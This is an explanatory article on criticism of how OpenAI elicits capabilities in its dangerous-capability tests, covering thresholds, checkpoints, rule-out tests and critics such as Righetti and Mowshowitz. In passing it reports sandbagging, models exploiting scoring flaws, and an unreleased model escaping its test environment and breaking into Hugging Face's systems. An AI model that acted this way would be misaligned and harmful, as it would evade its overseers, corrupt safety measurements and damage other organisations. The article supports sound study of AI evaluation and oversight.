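# Criticism of capability elicitation in OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing

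## Capability elicitation and OpenAI's risk thresholds

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. These tests give a model tasks that stand in for steps toward severe harm, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure needed to make a biological weapon, or breaking into a computer system built for the test. OpenAI compares the results with thresholds in a published policy, the Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold. Several researchers, one of whom used to run this testing, argue that OpenAI's tests have understated what its models could do.

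Capability elicitation means using training, tools, prompting or repeated attempts to get the strongest performance a model can give on a task. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model scoring below what it could achieve.

### Why a score depends on the test

Suppose testers have a hundred small programs, each with a security flaw, and want to know how many a model can break into. In one test, the model reads each program's code and gives a single answer. If it misjudges how the program behaves, nothing corrects the mistake. In another test, the same model has a terminal, where it can run the program, try an attack, read the error message and try again. Say it breaks into 20 programs without the terminal and 60 with it. A reader who saw only the first result would think the model far less dangerous than it is.

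Those numbers are invented, but the effect is real. A model's harness is the software around it that gives it tools, memory, retries and a control loop. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions can let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would get with better elicitation. In the example, the gap is 40 points, or more if an even better setup exists. A single score doesn't show how large the gap is, so someone has to run the better test to find out. This makes the dispute hard to settle from outside, and it is also why OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

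OpenAI accepts the principle behind the criticism. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it aims to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from the model. It commits to testing with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best harnesses available at the time. Its 2026 playbook states that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure." Other developers have made similar promises, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation as a common element of these policies. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether OpenAI's practice has met a standard that OpenAI and its critics both endorse.

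Scores can also be too high. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting scoring flaws. An inflated score leads a company to build safeguards before it needs them, but if the score is too low, the company may release a dangerous model without safeguards.

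In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). His account does not trace the misjudgment to any particular test score, so the incident is weak evidence about elicitation itself. It does show that OpenAI bases its precautions on its estimates of a model's ability, well before any release.

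### The thresholds and what they oblige OpenAI to do

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, labeled a beta, in December 2023. It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, spread or improve itself without human direction. In each category, a model could be rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI promised to score every model before and after applying safety measures, which it called mitigations. It could release a model only if the score after mitigations was Medium or below, and could continue developing one only if that score was High or below. A score of High before mitigations required the company to tighten its security to prevent theft of the model.

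Version 2, published in April 2025, is simpler, with three main categories and two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research. That list includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. The policy covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

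| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole production of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on well-defended targets from a high-level goal |
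| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it, and must protect it against theft. For self-improvement, High specifically requires only the protection against theft. At the Critical threshold, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough at that level.

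A model that reaches neither level triggers none of these duties, so most of the criticism is about negative rulings, in which OpenAI decided that a model had not reached High. OpenAI relied heavily on those rulings in the framework's early years. It wrote in version 2 that, until then, the limitations of its models had made it confident that they were safe to deploy, and that its evaluations had shown that even the most advanced ones could not pose severe risks if deployed without safeguards. If the evaluations were too weak, this reason for confidence was weak as well.

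The levels have since come into use. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published that September, designated a model as Critical for the first time, again in cybersecurity, after weeks in which OpenAI could not rule the level out.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced another revision of the Preparedness Framework, but two weeks later the company still judged Astra by version 2's definition of Critical. OpenAI (2026) also described the framework as the foundation of its approach in a separate governance document, which it issued to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

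### Who makes the ruling

A threshold ruling is OpenAI's decision on whether a model has reached a level in a given category. Under version 2, OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI safety leaders.

The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the automated scores stayed below the preset marks, it can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive," which might mean attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organization. The group considers the preset marks but isn't bound by them, since the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" on all the available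 evidence.

The group advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and leadership makes the decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process and can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but no body outside OpenAI has a vote.

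In the beta, OpenAI gave the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The steps of a test

Between the finished model and the ruling, testers make a series of choices, and critics have found fault with each.

1. Choose the model version. Training leaves behind many checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different points in the process, and the launched model is one of them. Critics charge that OpenAI has based results on unfinished checkpoints that were weaker than the model it went on to release.

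2. Remove refusals. Released models decline many harmful requests, and on a test a refusal looks the same as a failure. Testers therefore want a helpful-only model, a research version without the training that makes it refuse (OpenAI's earlier reports call it "pre-mitigation"). The worry is that leftover refusals pass for inability.

3. Train for the task. Task-specific fine-tuning is further training on one dangerous task, to see how far the model's ability there can go. Critics say that OpenAI did too little of it, and that in version 2 the company narrowed its earlier commitment to test models trained in this way.

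4. Build the harness and set the budget. Testers decide which tools the model gets, how much text it may produce and how many attempts it has. A common measure is pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts; a larger *k* can only raise it. Here the complaint is of weak tools and small budgets.

5. Rule on the scores. OpenAI often needs to show that a model lacks an ability, and for that it can use a rule-out test: if the model fails something easier than the real task, it presumably cannot do the real task. According to critics, OpenAI has drawn reassuring conclusions from tests that could not support them.

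6. Report. With each major model OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests and their results. Critics object that the cards leave out details a reader would need to judge how hard the testers tried.

A shortfall in the version, the training or the harness directly affects the ruling. The Safety Advisory Group can discount a score it suspects is too low or order more tests, but only if it knows that something was missing. The last item on the list matters for the same reason, since outsiders who want to argue that a test was too weak have to start from what OpenAI discloses about it.

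### The critics

Steven Adler previously led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to his author page at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He now writes a newsletter about managing advanced AI. His main complaint is about task-specific fine-tuning. His experience makes him a strong source on what thorough testing involves, though less so on what OpenAI has done since he left.

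Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he judged version 2 "clearly better" than the beta, with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together. He also found it underspecified and "totally inadequate," especially on the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. He noted that the framework contains very little about the tests themselves, so anyone who wants to assess them must read the system cards. He called the tests "a mixed bag."

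Luca Righetti examined the question while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funded much AI safety research. He focused on OpenAI's chemical and biological tests and whether their results justified the company's conclusions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator whose newsletter covers new models and safety policies, has several objections to version 2, including one about its scope. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he objected to the removal of persuasion from the capabilities OpenAI tracks. He gave OpenAI's reasoning to the company's own o3 model, whose output described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. This objection is separate from the one about elicitation but relevant to it, because careful elicitation doesn't help with an ability that the company no longer tracks.

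Unlike the other four, METR runs its own tests on OpenAI's models, and since GPT-5 it has had access to records of the models' intermediate reasoning that the public does not see. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR was one of four organizations that began assessments from inside the company in November 2026. METR can therefore check some things that the others have to infer from system cards, but it depends on OpenAI's permission to do so.

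## What a test must show before it can rule a danger out

If a model breaks into a test system, the testers learn that it can, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with those tools and on those attempts. A ruling that a model is below the High threshold is a claim about the most the model can do, so OpenAI needs some estimate of how much better it could have done than it did in the test.

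### The arithmetic of a negative ruling

Let *S* be the model's measured score, and *T* the score at which testers would conclude that it has reached the threshold. Let *C* be the score that a determined attacker could get from the model with better elicitation. Nobody observes *C*, but it can't be lower than *S*, because the attacker could repeat whatever the testers did. If *g* is the largest plausible elicitation gap, then

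*S* ≤ *C* ≤ *S* + *g*

To rule that the model has crossed the threshold, testers need *C* to be at least *T*. A measured score of *T* or more establishes that, and they don't have to estimate *g* at all, since better elicitation could only raise the score further. (The score does have to be genuine, without leaked answers or exploited scoring flaws.) To rule that the model has not crossed, they need *C* to be below *T*, and they can count on that only if

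*S* + *g* < *T*

Suppose the threshold *T* is 60. A model that scores 65 has crossed it. If better elicitation could add at most 10 points (*g* = 10), a model that scores 45 has not crossed it, because it could reach only 55. If *g* is 20, the same model could reach 65, so the test cannot rule the danger out. Any score between *T* − *g* and *T* is inconclusive, and the testers must then either improve the elicitation, which shrinks *g*, or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

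A test score can have narrow error bars and still be far below what the model can do. The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, both government bodies, tested a version of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. They calculated their error bars from the variation in scores across tasks, and warned that the bars did not reflect how results might change with a different agent design (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their harness to compensate, but noted that a version better optimized for tools might score higher on many of the tests.

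### OpenAI's lower bounds and the critics' reply

OpenAI agrees that its test results show only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the o1 system card, under the heading "Preparedness evaluations as a lower bound," that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could bring out behavior that its tests had missed. Studies with human participants have a similar limit, because people who work with a model for weeks or months may get more from it than they do in a short trial. OpenAI concluded that releasing models in stages and monitoring their use was an important way to learn more.

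OpenAI repeated the warning in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models that it ruled below High in every category. It made a stronger statement about its hacking challenges, writing that better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance." So by OpenAI's own account, *g* could be large on that test.

Mowshowitz accepted the description but objected to how OpenAI used it. "What you need, when determining whether a model is safe, is an upper bound!" he wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). He said he would be surprised if o1 really belonged at High, but he worried that OpenAI could rate a High model as Medium if it repeated the same mistakes on a stronger model. He wanted testers to anticipate, before release, the gains from better tools.

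Stein-Perlman made a similar reply to version 2 of the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities," and proposed that testers could do this by adding a safety buffer to their results. This buffer, the *g* of the formula, is a conservative estimate of what better elicitation, and perhaps better tests, would add. He noted that OpenAI does not mention a buffer and hardly mentions forecasting, which was more prominent in the beta.

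OpenAI has a partial answer in version 2, where it follows its remark about lower bounds with "We incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments." It could do this, for example, by deliberately setting the preset marks for its automated tests low. Lowering *T* by 15 points has the same effect as adding 15 points to *S*, so a low mark could serve as a buffer even if OpenAI doesn't call it one.

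But the framework gives no figures for the marks and no method for choosing them, so a reader can't tell whether they include any margin. The Safety Advisory Group isn't bound by the marks, so it could also allow for *g* informally when judging how sound the tests were. OpenAI explicitly mentions a "conservative upper bound" only in its plan for sandbagging, as one possible response if a model deliberately underperforms. A model that underperforms because its harness is poor creates the same problem for the ruling, but OpenAI sets out no equivalent response.

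Evaluators sometimes decline to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. METR received o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, six days before the testing period ended. OpenAI's o1-preview system card (2024) reports that METR's initial results were no better than those of the best public model. METR still said that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do. Small improvements to the harness had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In the terms used here, METR had a modest *S* and good reason to think that *g* was large.

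### Righetti's two conditions

The formula takes *T* as given, but nobody can directly test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Testers use safer tasks instead, so ruling out the danger depends on how those tasks relate to it.

Discussing o1-preview in the autumn of 2024, Righetti argued that a test can rule out a danger only if the test is clearly easier than the real threat and the model clearly fails it. Similarly, a driving examiner who watches someone fail to start a car can conclude that they can't drive across the country. The examiner couldn't conclude this if the task were harder than the drive or had little to do with it, or if the candidate started the car on the third try.

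A model clearly fails a test when its score (*S*) plus the gain that better elicitation could add (*g*) is still below the threshold (*T*). A model that falls a few points short of experts under a basic setup has not clearly failed.

If a model passes a rule-out test, the testers can't use that test to rule the danger out and have to look for other evidence. Passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, just as someone who can start a car may still be a hopeless driver.

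The conditions also conflict. An easy test meets the requirement about difficulty, but a strong model will pass it. Testers can make the questions harder until the model fails, but then failure is weaker evidence, because someone might carry out the real threat without being able to answer the questions. As models improve, fewer tests are both easy enough to meet the requirement and hard enough for the model to fail. By the time of o3, OpenAI was describing its long-form questions on biological threats as close to saturation, the point where the questions no longer distinguish between models.

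### The o1-preview ruling

OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for biological threats under the beta framework. Medium meant the model could help experts reproduce a known threat. High would have meant it could enable someone with only basic training to create one, and would have held up the release. OpenAI said the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace."

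OpenAI was preparing a study in real laboratories with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before it had results to report. Righetti pointed out that, in the meantime, the claim about laboratory skills rested on three multiple-choice tests. On ProtocolQA, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures, o1-preview did about as well as experts with internet access. The other two tests show how each of his conditions can fail.

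OpenAI built its tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its questions cover practical details that people usually learn by doing the work or from someone who has. Righetti thought a clear failure on this test could be decent evidence that a model can't help a novice much, although OpenAI had published no sample questions to show how hard the test was.

The helpful-only version of o1-preview scored 69.1%, against 66.7% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI described the newer model as "non-trivially" better, but Righetti thought the increase looked trivial. OpenAI also gave no score for human experts, and that comparison mattered more. Without an expert score, *T* was unknown, and a reader could not tell whether 69.1% was a failure. Righetti noted that well-known multiple-choice tests contain many flawed or disputed questions. In one, only 43% of the virology questions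 were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar defects, a score of 69% might already match the experts. A single average could also hide a much higher score on one pathogen and a lower one on another.

Three months later, in the December card for o1, OpenAI put the median expert's score at 57% and the experts' consensus at 80%. Every model it tested beat the median expert, and none reached the consensus. The o1-preview model had beaten the median by about 12 points and fallen about 11 points short of the consensus, so ruling out danger by the consensus standard would have required *g* to be smaller than about 11 points. Neither comparison shows a clear failure. GPT-4o also beat the median expert, and OpenAI had rated that model Low, so a good score on this test was evidently compatible with little danger. That is a fair defense of the rating, but relying on it means giving up the test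 as a way to rule anything out.

In the Cloning Scenarios test, test-takers read about multi-step experiments in copying and joining pieces of DNA, then answer questions about the results, such as how long the final strand should be. Guessing scores 20%. Experts score about 60%, typically taking between 10 minutes and an hour per question with specialized software. The helpful-only o1-preview scored 39.4%, roughly halfway between the two.

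On this test, the model did score about 20 points below the experts. If the expert score stands in for *T*, the ruling holds as long as better elicitation would have added less than that. Righetti gave several reasons to think it might have added more. OpenAI had the model answer each question in one go, whereas experts break the problem into smaller parts. The model also had no DNA software. And a novice working with the model might do better than the model alone by giving it the problem in parts.

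Earlier results from OpenAI suggest that a model's score when working alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps a person. On a set of long-form biology questions, novices with internet access scored 20–30%, and with GPT-4o's help they scored 50–70%. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o on its own scored close to zero on what seem to be similar questions. The comparison is rough because, as Righetti acknowledged, OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between.

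In a pilot study published about a month after OpenAI's card, the US AI Safety Institute tested one of the missing elements by giving o1-preview and other models a set of tools that included DNA software. Scores rose on another biology task, but the tools had "no clear effect" on the cloning questions, and some models did slightly worse. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's side of the argument because it comes from a direct attempt to close the suspected gap.

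The cloning result still comes from only one attempt. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used questions from the same collection as the cloning test. On questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, the model scored well below human experts without tools but above them with tools. The effect of tools evidently varies widely between kinds of question, even within molecular biology. The institutes also expected users to find techniques that they had missed in their short testing period.

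The score was also imprecise. OpenAI used only 33 cloning questions, so 39.4% means 13 right answers, and each question is worth about 3 percentage points. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 23% to 56%, which doesn't account for any error from weak elicitation. Four of the five results that OpenAI published for this test, including GPT-4o's, were exactly 39.4%, and Righetti wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. Some older models from other developers also seemed to have scored higher, including an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 50%. Weak elicitation is a plausible reason for a newer and generally stronger model to score below older ones.

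The larger problem with the cloning test is its relevance. FutureHouse, a research organization, created it to find out whether AI could help professional biologists with new research. Making some viruses may involve easier cloning than the test does, and some biological and chemical threats involve no cloning. A model could fail every question and still help a novice through a different route. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reached a similar judgment about the wider collection of tests. It rated a separate test of virology troubleshooting as substantially more informative about real danger, partly because that test covers the practical knowledge needed to produce animal viruses.

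The tacit-knowledge test may well have been relevant, but o1-preview didn't clearly fail it. The model did fall short of experts on the cloning test, but failure there would have proved little about novices. OpenAI's other biological tests didn't rule out help to novices either. In one of them, biology experts compared the helpful-only model's answers with those of human experts, and preferred the model's for accuracy 72% of the time. That fits a finding that the model helps experts, but it doesn't show that the model can't help novices.

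Later results were more mixed. OpenAI rewrote the ProtocolQA questions in December so that models had to write their own answers, which is closer to real laboratory work, and every model scored below the median expert. On BioLP-Bench, another troubleshooting test, o1-preview scored 36%, against a published expert average of 38.4%. Righetti said he couldn't tell from the published tests whether o1-preview was High, and didn't know whether OpenAI could tell either. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for outsiders to make the argument, which other companies often didn't do.

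### How large a margin is reasonable

The demand for an upper bound, taken literally, is impossible to meet, because no amount of testing can prove that nobody will find a better prompt or build a better harness. If *g* has no limit, then *S* + *g* is never below *T*, and OpenAI would have to treat every model as dangerous, including those that plainly are not. The critics need a weaker demand, such as Stein-Perlman's buffer, which is a conservative estimate that could turn out to be wrong.

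The estimate is limited by how much access attackers have and how long the ruling must hold. OpenAI says the effort put into elicitation should depend on how much access people will have. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it freely, while someone who reaches it only through OpenAI's servers can't. The ruling has to hold until OpenAI tests again, so a buffer for three months can be smaller than one for three years. But the estimate can't assume that novices will remain clumsy, because they can copy a harness that an expert has shared.

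The tests also provide evidence about *g*. The remaining gap is probably small if another week of work on the harness adds nothing, but probably not if every fix still raises the score, as METR found with o1-preview. Testers can also read through the failures. METR judged that around 70% of the full o1 model's failures on its tasks were likely spurious, for example because the model misused the tools provided. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If fixing those failures turned them all into successes, the score would rise to 82%. That is too high as a forecast, since some of the repaired attempts would fail for other reasons, but it is a usable upper estimate.

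METR has also published the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. One of its conditions for treating a model as safe is that the model scores "substantially lower" than human experts, and than the leading models of early 2024, on cheap tests. "Substantially" is vague, but this hardly matters for a weak model, because its scores leave room for a very generous *g*. OpenAI's models don't have that room. When a model already scores close to experts, even a modest *g* puts it over the threshold.

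Anthropic's Claude 3 models had not triggered any of the company's hard tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But Anthropic, a rival developer, estimated a 30% chance that they would trigger at least one within three months, as elicitation techniques improved. Righetti noted that OpenAI's report on o1-preview contained no such forecast.

A forecast like this replaces a single value of *g* with a probability that *S* + *g* will reach *T*. It gives the company a date by which to test again and a reason to start on safeguards, and outsiders can later check how accurate it was. A 30% chance of crossing *T* within three months is high if crossing means that a novice could make a weapon, and much less alarming if the tests were designed to give warning well before that point. Someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime and how much risk is acceptable, but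 the forecast gives them a specific probability to debate.

OpenAI's remedy is to monitor how people use a model after release, which reduces the harm from a wrong ruling. If users of a hosted model find a dangerous technique, OpenAI can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Stein-Perlman gave this some weight, and expected that small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse. But one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that its harm would be immediate or irreversible. Monitoring is least useful against such harms, and a safety margin only helps if it is in place before release.

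## Choosing which version of the model to test

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and the resulting base model already has most of the finished product's knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge. OpenAI rewards its reasoning models for solving problems, teaches them to follow instructions and format tool commands, and trains them to refuse some requests. This work can continue until shortly before launch, and each saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, behaves a little differently from the last.

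The most reliable test uses the exact version that the public will get. But a study with human participants, or a campaign of attacks by hired experts, can take weeks. If it starts only when the model is finished, the company has to delay the release until it ends. Developers therefore run some tests on earlier checkpoints and argue that the results still hold for the released version.

That argument adds a term to the condition for a negative ruling. Let *S* be the score of the earlier checkpoint, *g* the largest plausible elicitation gap and *T* the score at the threshold, as before. Let *d* be the points that the remaining training adds. Testers can then rule that the released model is below the threshold only if

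*S* + *d* + *g* < *T*

Sometimes *d* is negative, because safety training can lower scores. Testers can estimate *d* by running their automated tests on both versions. If the automated scores barely change, the slow tests' results probably wouldn't have changed much either, but if the automated scores rise sharply, the slow results are out of date.

OpenAI's usual reason for treating *d* as small is that the base model hasn't changed. This is a fair reason on tests of knowledge, but a weaker one on tests with tools, where a model can know what to do and still fail. Suppose a hacking task takes 60 commands, and one badly formatted command ruins the attempt. A model that garbles 2% of its commands gets through about 30% of attempts. If a little more training cuts the error rate to 0.5%, it gets through about 74%, without having learned anything about hacking. (These figures are invented. Real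 models recover from some errors, and repeated attempts make up for random slips, though not for a mistake that the model makes every time.)

OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, reports that it scored 0% on a test that asked it to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI suspected poor instruction-following, since the model kept calling a tool that didn't exist, even after repeated corrections. A later checkpoint trained from the same base model might have scored much higher without that problem.

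### The o1 system card

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on December 5, 2024, three months after o1-preview. The full version was supposed to be better, but it did the same as or worse than o1-preview in several of the tests in its system card.

| Test | o1-preview | o1, as tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 25% | 13% |
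| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| Machine-learning competitions, at least a bronze medal in 10 attempts | 37% | about 24% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 41.3% | 40.9% |

In the hacking challenges, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. It had a Linux machine with standard hacking tools and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. OpenAI doesn't use the high-school challenges in its risk rulings, so the fall from 25% to 13% at the collegiate level is the most important of the three.

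OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It concluded that o1 did not advance real-world hacking enough for a Medium rating in cybersecurity, and rated it Low.

These scores came from a slightly earlier version of the model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests and the red teaming by outside experts on what it called a near-final checkpoint, then improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. It called these improvements incremental, pointed out that the base model was the same, and concluded that the earlier results still applied.

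These explanations don't fit together well. If weak instruction-following held the tested checkpoint back, and OpenAI then improved instruction-following, the released model should have done better on the hacking challenges. OpenAI didn't estimate how much better. The challenges ran automatically, so OpenAI could have repeated them on the released model, but the card doesn't include those scores.

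The comparison with o1-preview was also uneven, because OpenAI compared the finished version of the old model with an unfinished version of the new one. OpenAI noted that the o1-preview results in the new card came from the deployed version, not the near-final checkpoint it had tested in September. This difference may account for some of the apparent decline.

### Mowshowitz's charge and Roon's explanation

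Mowshowitz first drafted his review without knowing that the low scores came from an earlier checkpoint. He took them for a failure of elicitation and refused to believe them. After learning this, he rewrote the review to argue instead that OpenAI had released a card under o1's name, on the day o1 launched, that reported danger tests of a substantially weaker model. He called the hacking score "a completely obsolete result that tells us nothing." He also asked how long before release OpenAI had locked the build, and whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful configuration that OpenAI launched at the same time.

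He had learned about the checkpoint from an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon. Replying to people who had noticed the poor scores, Roon wrote that the tests had used an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well," and that the released o1 beat o1-preview in every way that mattered. Roon wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better. When asked why OpenAI didn't rerun the tests and revise the card, he answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. He added that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do.

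That last point is somewhat persuasive. A company that only needs to know whether a model is below a threshold doesn't need a precise score, and a slightly older checkpoint is good enough if the model is far below it. But a score that is too low matters more in a safety decision than in an advertisement, where it only makes the model look less impressive. To rely on the older score, OpenAI would have needed to show that the gap to the threshold was larger than any likely gain from the later training.

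Mowshowitz sent OpenAI his draft on December 11 and asked which parts of the card described the released model. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13. On December 17, OpenAI launched an improved o1. Two days later, it added a section to the card listing which tests had used which checkpoint, and explained in a footnote that none of the tests covered the new version.

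The added section confirms his main charge and corrects him on two details. He had assumed that the refusal and jailbreak tests also used the old checkpoint, but OpenAI ran those on the December 5 release and used the older, weaker model to test for catastrophic risk. He had also guessed that METR tested the final o1, because METR's results looked much stronger than OpenAI's, but METR had an earlier checkpoint too.

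### Did the checkpoint change o1's rating?

A later score on SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how much o1 gained. The near-final checkpoint solved 40.9% of the problems in December, and eight weeks later OpenAI's o3-mini card listed o1 at 48%. The later test used only 477 of the 500 problems, but that can't explain much of the rise. Even if the checkpoint had failed all 23 omitted problems, leaving them out would have raised its score only to about 43%. The other 5 points probably reflect a better version of the model, perhaps the December 17 update, though OpenAI may also have changed the harness.

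A gain of that size on the hacking challenges would have brought o1 roughly level with o1-preview, which OpenAI had also rated Low. The real gain could have been larger, since the hacking challenges require much more tool use. Mowshowitz thought o1 might belong at Medium in more categories than OpenAI had recognized. Under the beta framework, though, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, so correcting the rating would not have changed the decision to release o1.

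A mistake at the High threshold is much less likely. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 solved 68% of the collegiate challenges and 59% of the professional ones, and still rated it below High under version 2's definition. The released o1 would have had to score far above its 13% to match o3. The episode is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's procedure than about the danger of o1.

### A score on either side of the experts

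OpenAI's tests of o1-preview show that the choice of checkpoint can affect the score even on a quiz without tools. In ProtocolQA, a test-taker reads a laboratory procedure that contains an error and chooses the right fix from a list. In its September 2024 system card, OpenAI plotted a near-final checkpoint's score of 74.5% and noted that the final model scored 81%. Human experts who could search the internet scored about 79%, according to the test's creators at FutureHouse.

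The near-final checkpoint scored 4.5 points below the expert average, and the released model scored 2 points above it. If OpenAI used the same 108 questions that it later rewrote for o1, the gap between the two versions is about seven questions. The expert average is also imprecise, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that the released model outperforms experts.

With the expert score as *T*, the near-final checkpoint scored 4.5 points below *T*. That margin had to cover anything that might raise the result, including later training, better prompts and a search tool, but the last stretch of training alone added 6.5 points. If a tester had used only the first score to rule that the model was worse than experts, the ruling would have been out of date by launch, before anyone tried to improve the elicitation.

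Readers can make this comparison because OpenAI published both scores, which it didn't do for every test. The 69.1% on the tacit knowledge test also came from the near-final checkpoint, and the card gives no score for the final model. OpenAI wrote that the final model showed "slight further improvements on several evaluations" and that it had noted them where appropriate. How much a 6.5-point difference matters depends on how close the score is to the threshold for concern.

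### From months to days

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with a new model, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless."

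Some abilities take time to find. A person who knew about GPT-4's testing said that dangerous capabilities emerged two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Testers who worked the same way but stopped after a week would have missed them.

The newspaper also spoke to a former technical staff member, who criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints and then releasing a different model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes this complaint and another about fine-tuning, along with OpenAI's reply that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

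The models themselves may well be "nearly identical", since a few more days of post-training change a model's weights only slightly. But the ruling depends on scores, and on ProtocolQA, two versions of o1-preview that OpenAI considered close scored on opposite sides of the expert average. Roon had also defended the released o1 by stressing how much better it was than the checkpoint. OpenAI can reasonably hold that the versions differed on some tests and not on others, but it then has to say which tests, and in 2024 it mostly didn't.

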